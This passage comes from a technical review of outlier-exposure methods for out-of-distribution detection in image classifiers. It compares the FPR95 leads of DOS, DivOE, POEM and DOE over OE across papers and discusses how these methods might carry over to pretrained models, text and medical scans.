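On CIFAR-100, OE was barely better than the energy score without outliers by FPR95, and slightly worse by AUROC. In the DivOE experiments, which used the same pool with the usual test sets, OE had an FPR95 of 27.67%. The benchmark is also harder because its test data include CIFAR-10 images, which look much like those in CIFAR-100, and its auxiliary data contain known classes that OE wrongly trains the network to reject. UDG, from the team that built the benchmark, did much better than OE on CIFAR-10.

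These results still cast doubt on how much of OE's usual success comes from recognising unfamiliar content. The comparison doesn't include DOS, diverseMix, DivOE or DAL, so it is unclear whether their gains would shrink in the same way or prove more robust than OE's.

### Leads in later experiments

A reported gain can also be checked against other researchers' experiments. The table gives each method's lead over OE on CIFAR-100, in percentage points of FPR95. A negative number means OE did better.

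| Method | Lead in the original paper | Lead in later papers |
|---|---|---|
| POEM | 4.4 | 8.4, 3.1, 1.2 and −8.6 |
| DOE | 20.3 | 2.2 and −3.0 |
| DivOE | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| DOS | 22.7 with TI-300K, 6.8 with ImageNet-RC | 25.6 |

DOS holds up best on this measure. Sharifi and colleagues reran it while promoting a rival method and still found a large lead over OE, though they also found poor accuracy on the known classes. DivOE's lead was small to begin with and nearly vanished in the diverseMix experiments.

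The later results are not fully independent, because Bo Han of Hong Kong Baptist University co-authored the papers on DOE, DivOE and DAL. None of the other papers here reruns DAL or diverseMix, so the evidence for those two methods comes from the people who designed them. A more reliable ranking would need one outside group to run every method with the same pool, network and tuning effort.

### Larger photographs, pretrained models and other data

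The benchmark with ten known ImageNet classes does not use 32-pixel images, so it is a partial check on the CIFAR results. The table gives the FPR95 of DOS, random sampling with the same loss, OE and ReAct. ReAct caps unusually strong activations inside a trained network and needs no outliers.

| Test set | ReAct | OE | Random | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 20.38% | 21.10% | 29.05% | 22.78% |
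| SUN (scenes) | 24.20% | 28.72% | 30.52% | 24.0% |
| Places (scenes) | 33.85% | 30.70% | 30.38% | 25.31% |
| Textures | 47.30% | 14.59% | 23.97% | 10.76% |

DOS beat random sampling on all four sets. Its average gain was 7.8 points, the same as its gain on CIFAR-100 with TI-300K when iSUN and resized LSUN are left out. The match is partly luck, since the networks and pools differ, but 8 points is a more believable estimate of the benefit than the original 15.5.

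ReAct, which uses no auxiliary outliers, did about as well as DOS on iNaturalist and SUN. DOS did better on Places and especially on Textures, where ReAct wrongly accepted 47% of the pictures. For an app that mostly receives unfamiliar plants and animals, collecting a varied outlier pool might bring no improvement over using a better detection score.

Pretraining shrinks the differences further. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same ten classes, DOS led OE by only 0.7 points. CLIP's training data probably included many churches, plants and textures, so "out-of-distribution" here means only that an image is outside the ten chosen classes. A general-purpose model may already separate most kinds of content, which would leave less to gain from varied outliers.

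The experiments on DOS, DivOE and DAL all use photographs, so any benefit for other kinds of data is a guess based on how the methods work. Clustering requires only feature vectors, and DAL searches in feature space, so both could run on a text classifier with few changes. Blending pixels and taking gradient steps on them have no direct equivalent in text, because words are discrete. *DROID* blends embeddings instead, but not to widen an outlier pool.

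Medical scans would allow both blending and pixel-level gradient steps, but with a greater risk of mislabelling than photos of everyday objects. Small pixel changes won't make a photo of a traffic cone look like a sparrow, but two diagnoses may differ only by a faint shadow a few pixels wide. A small change could create or remove that shadow, and the classifier would then learn to reject a disease it is supposed to recognise.
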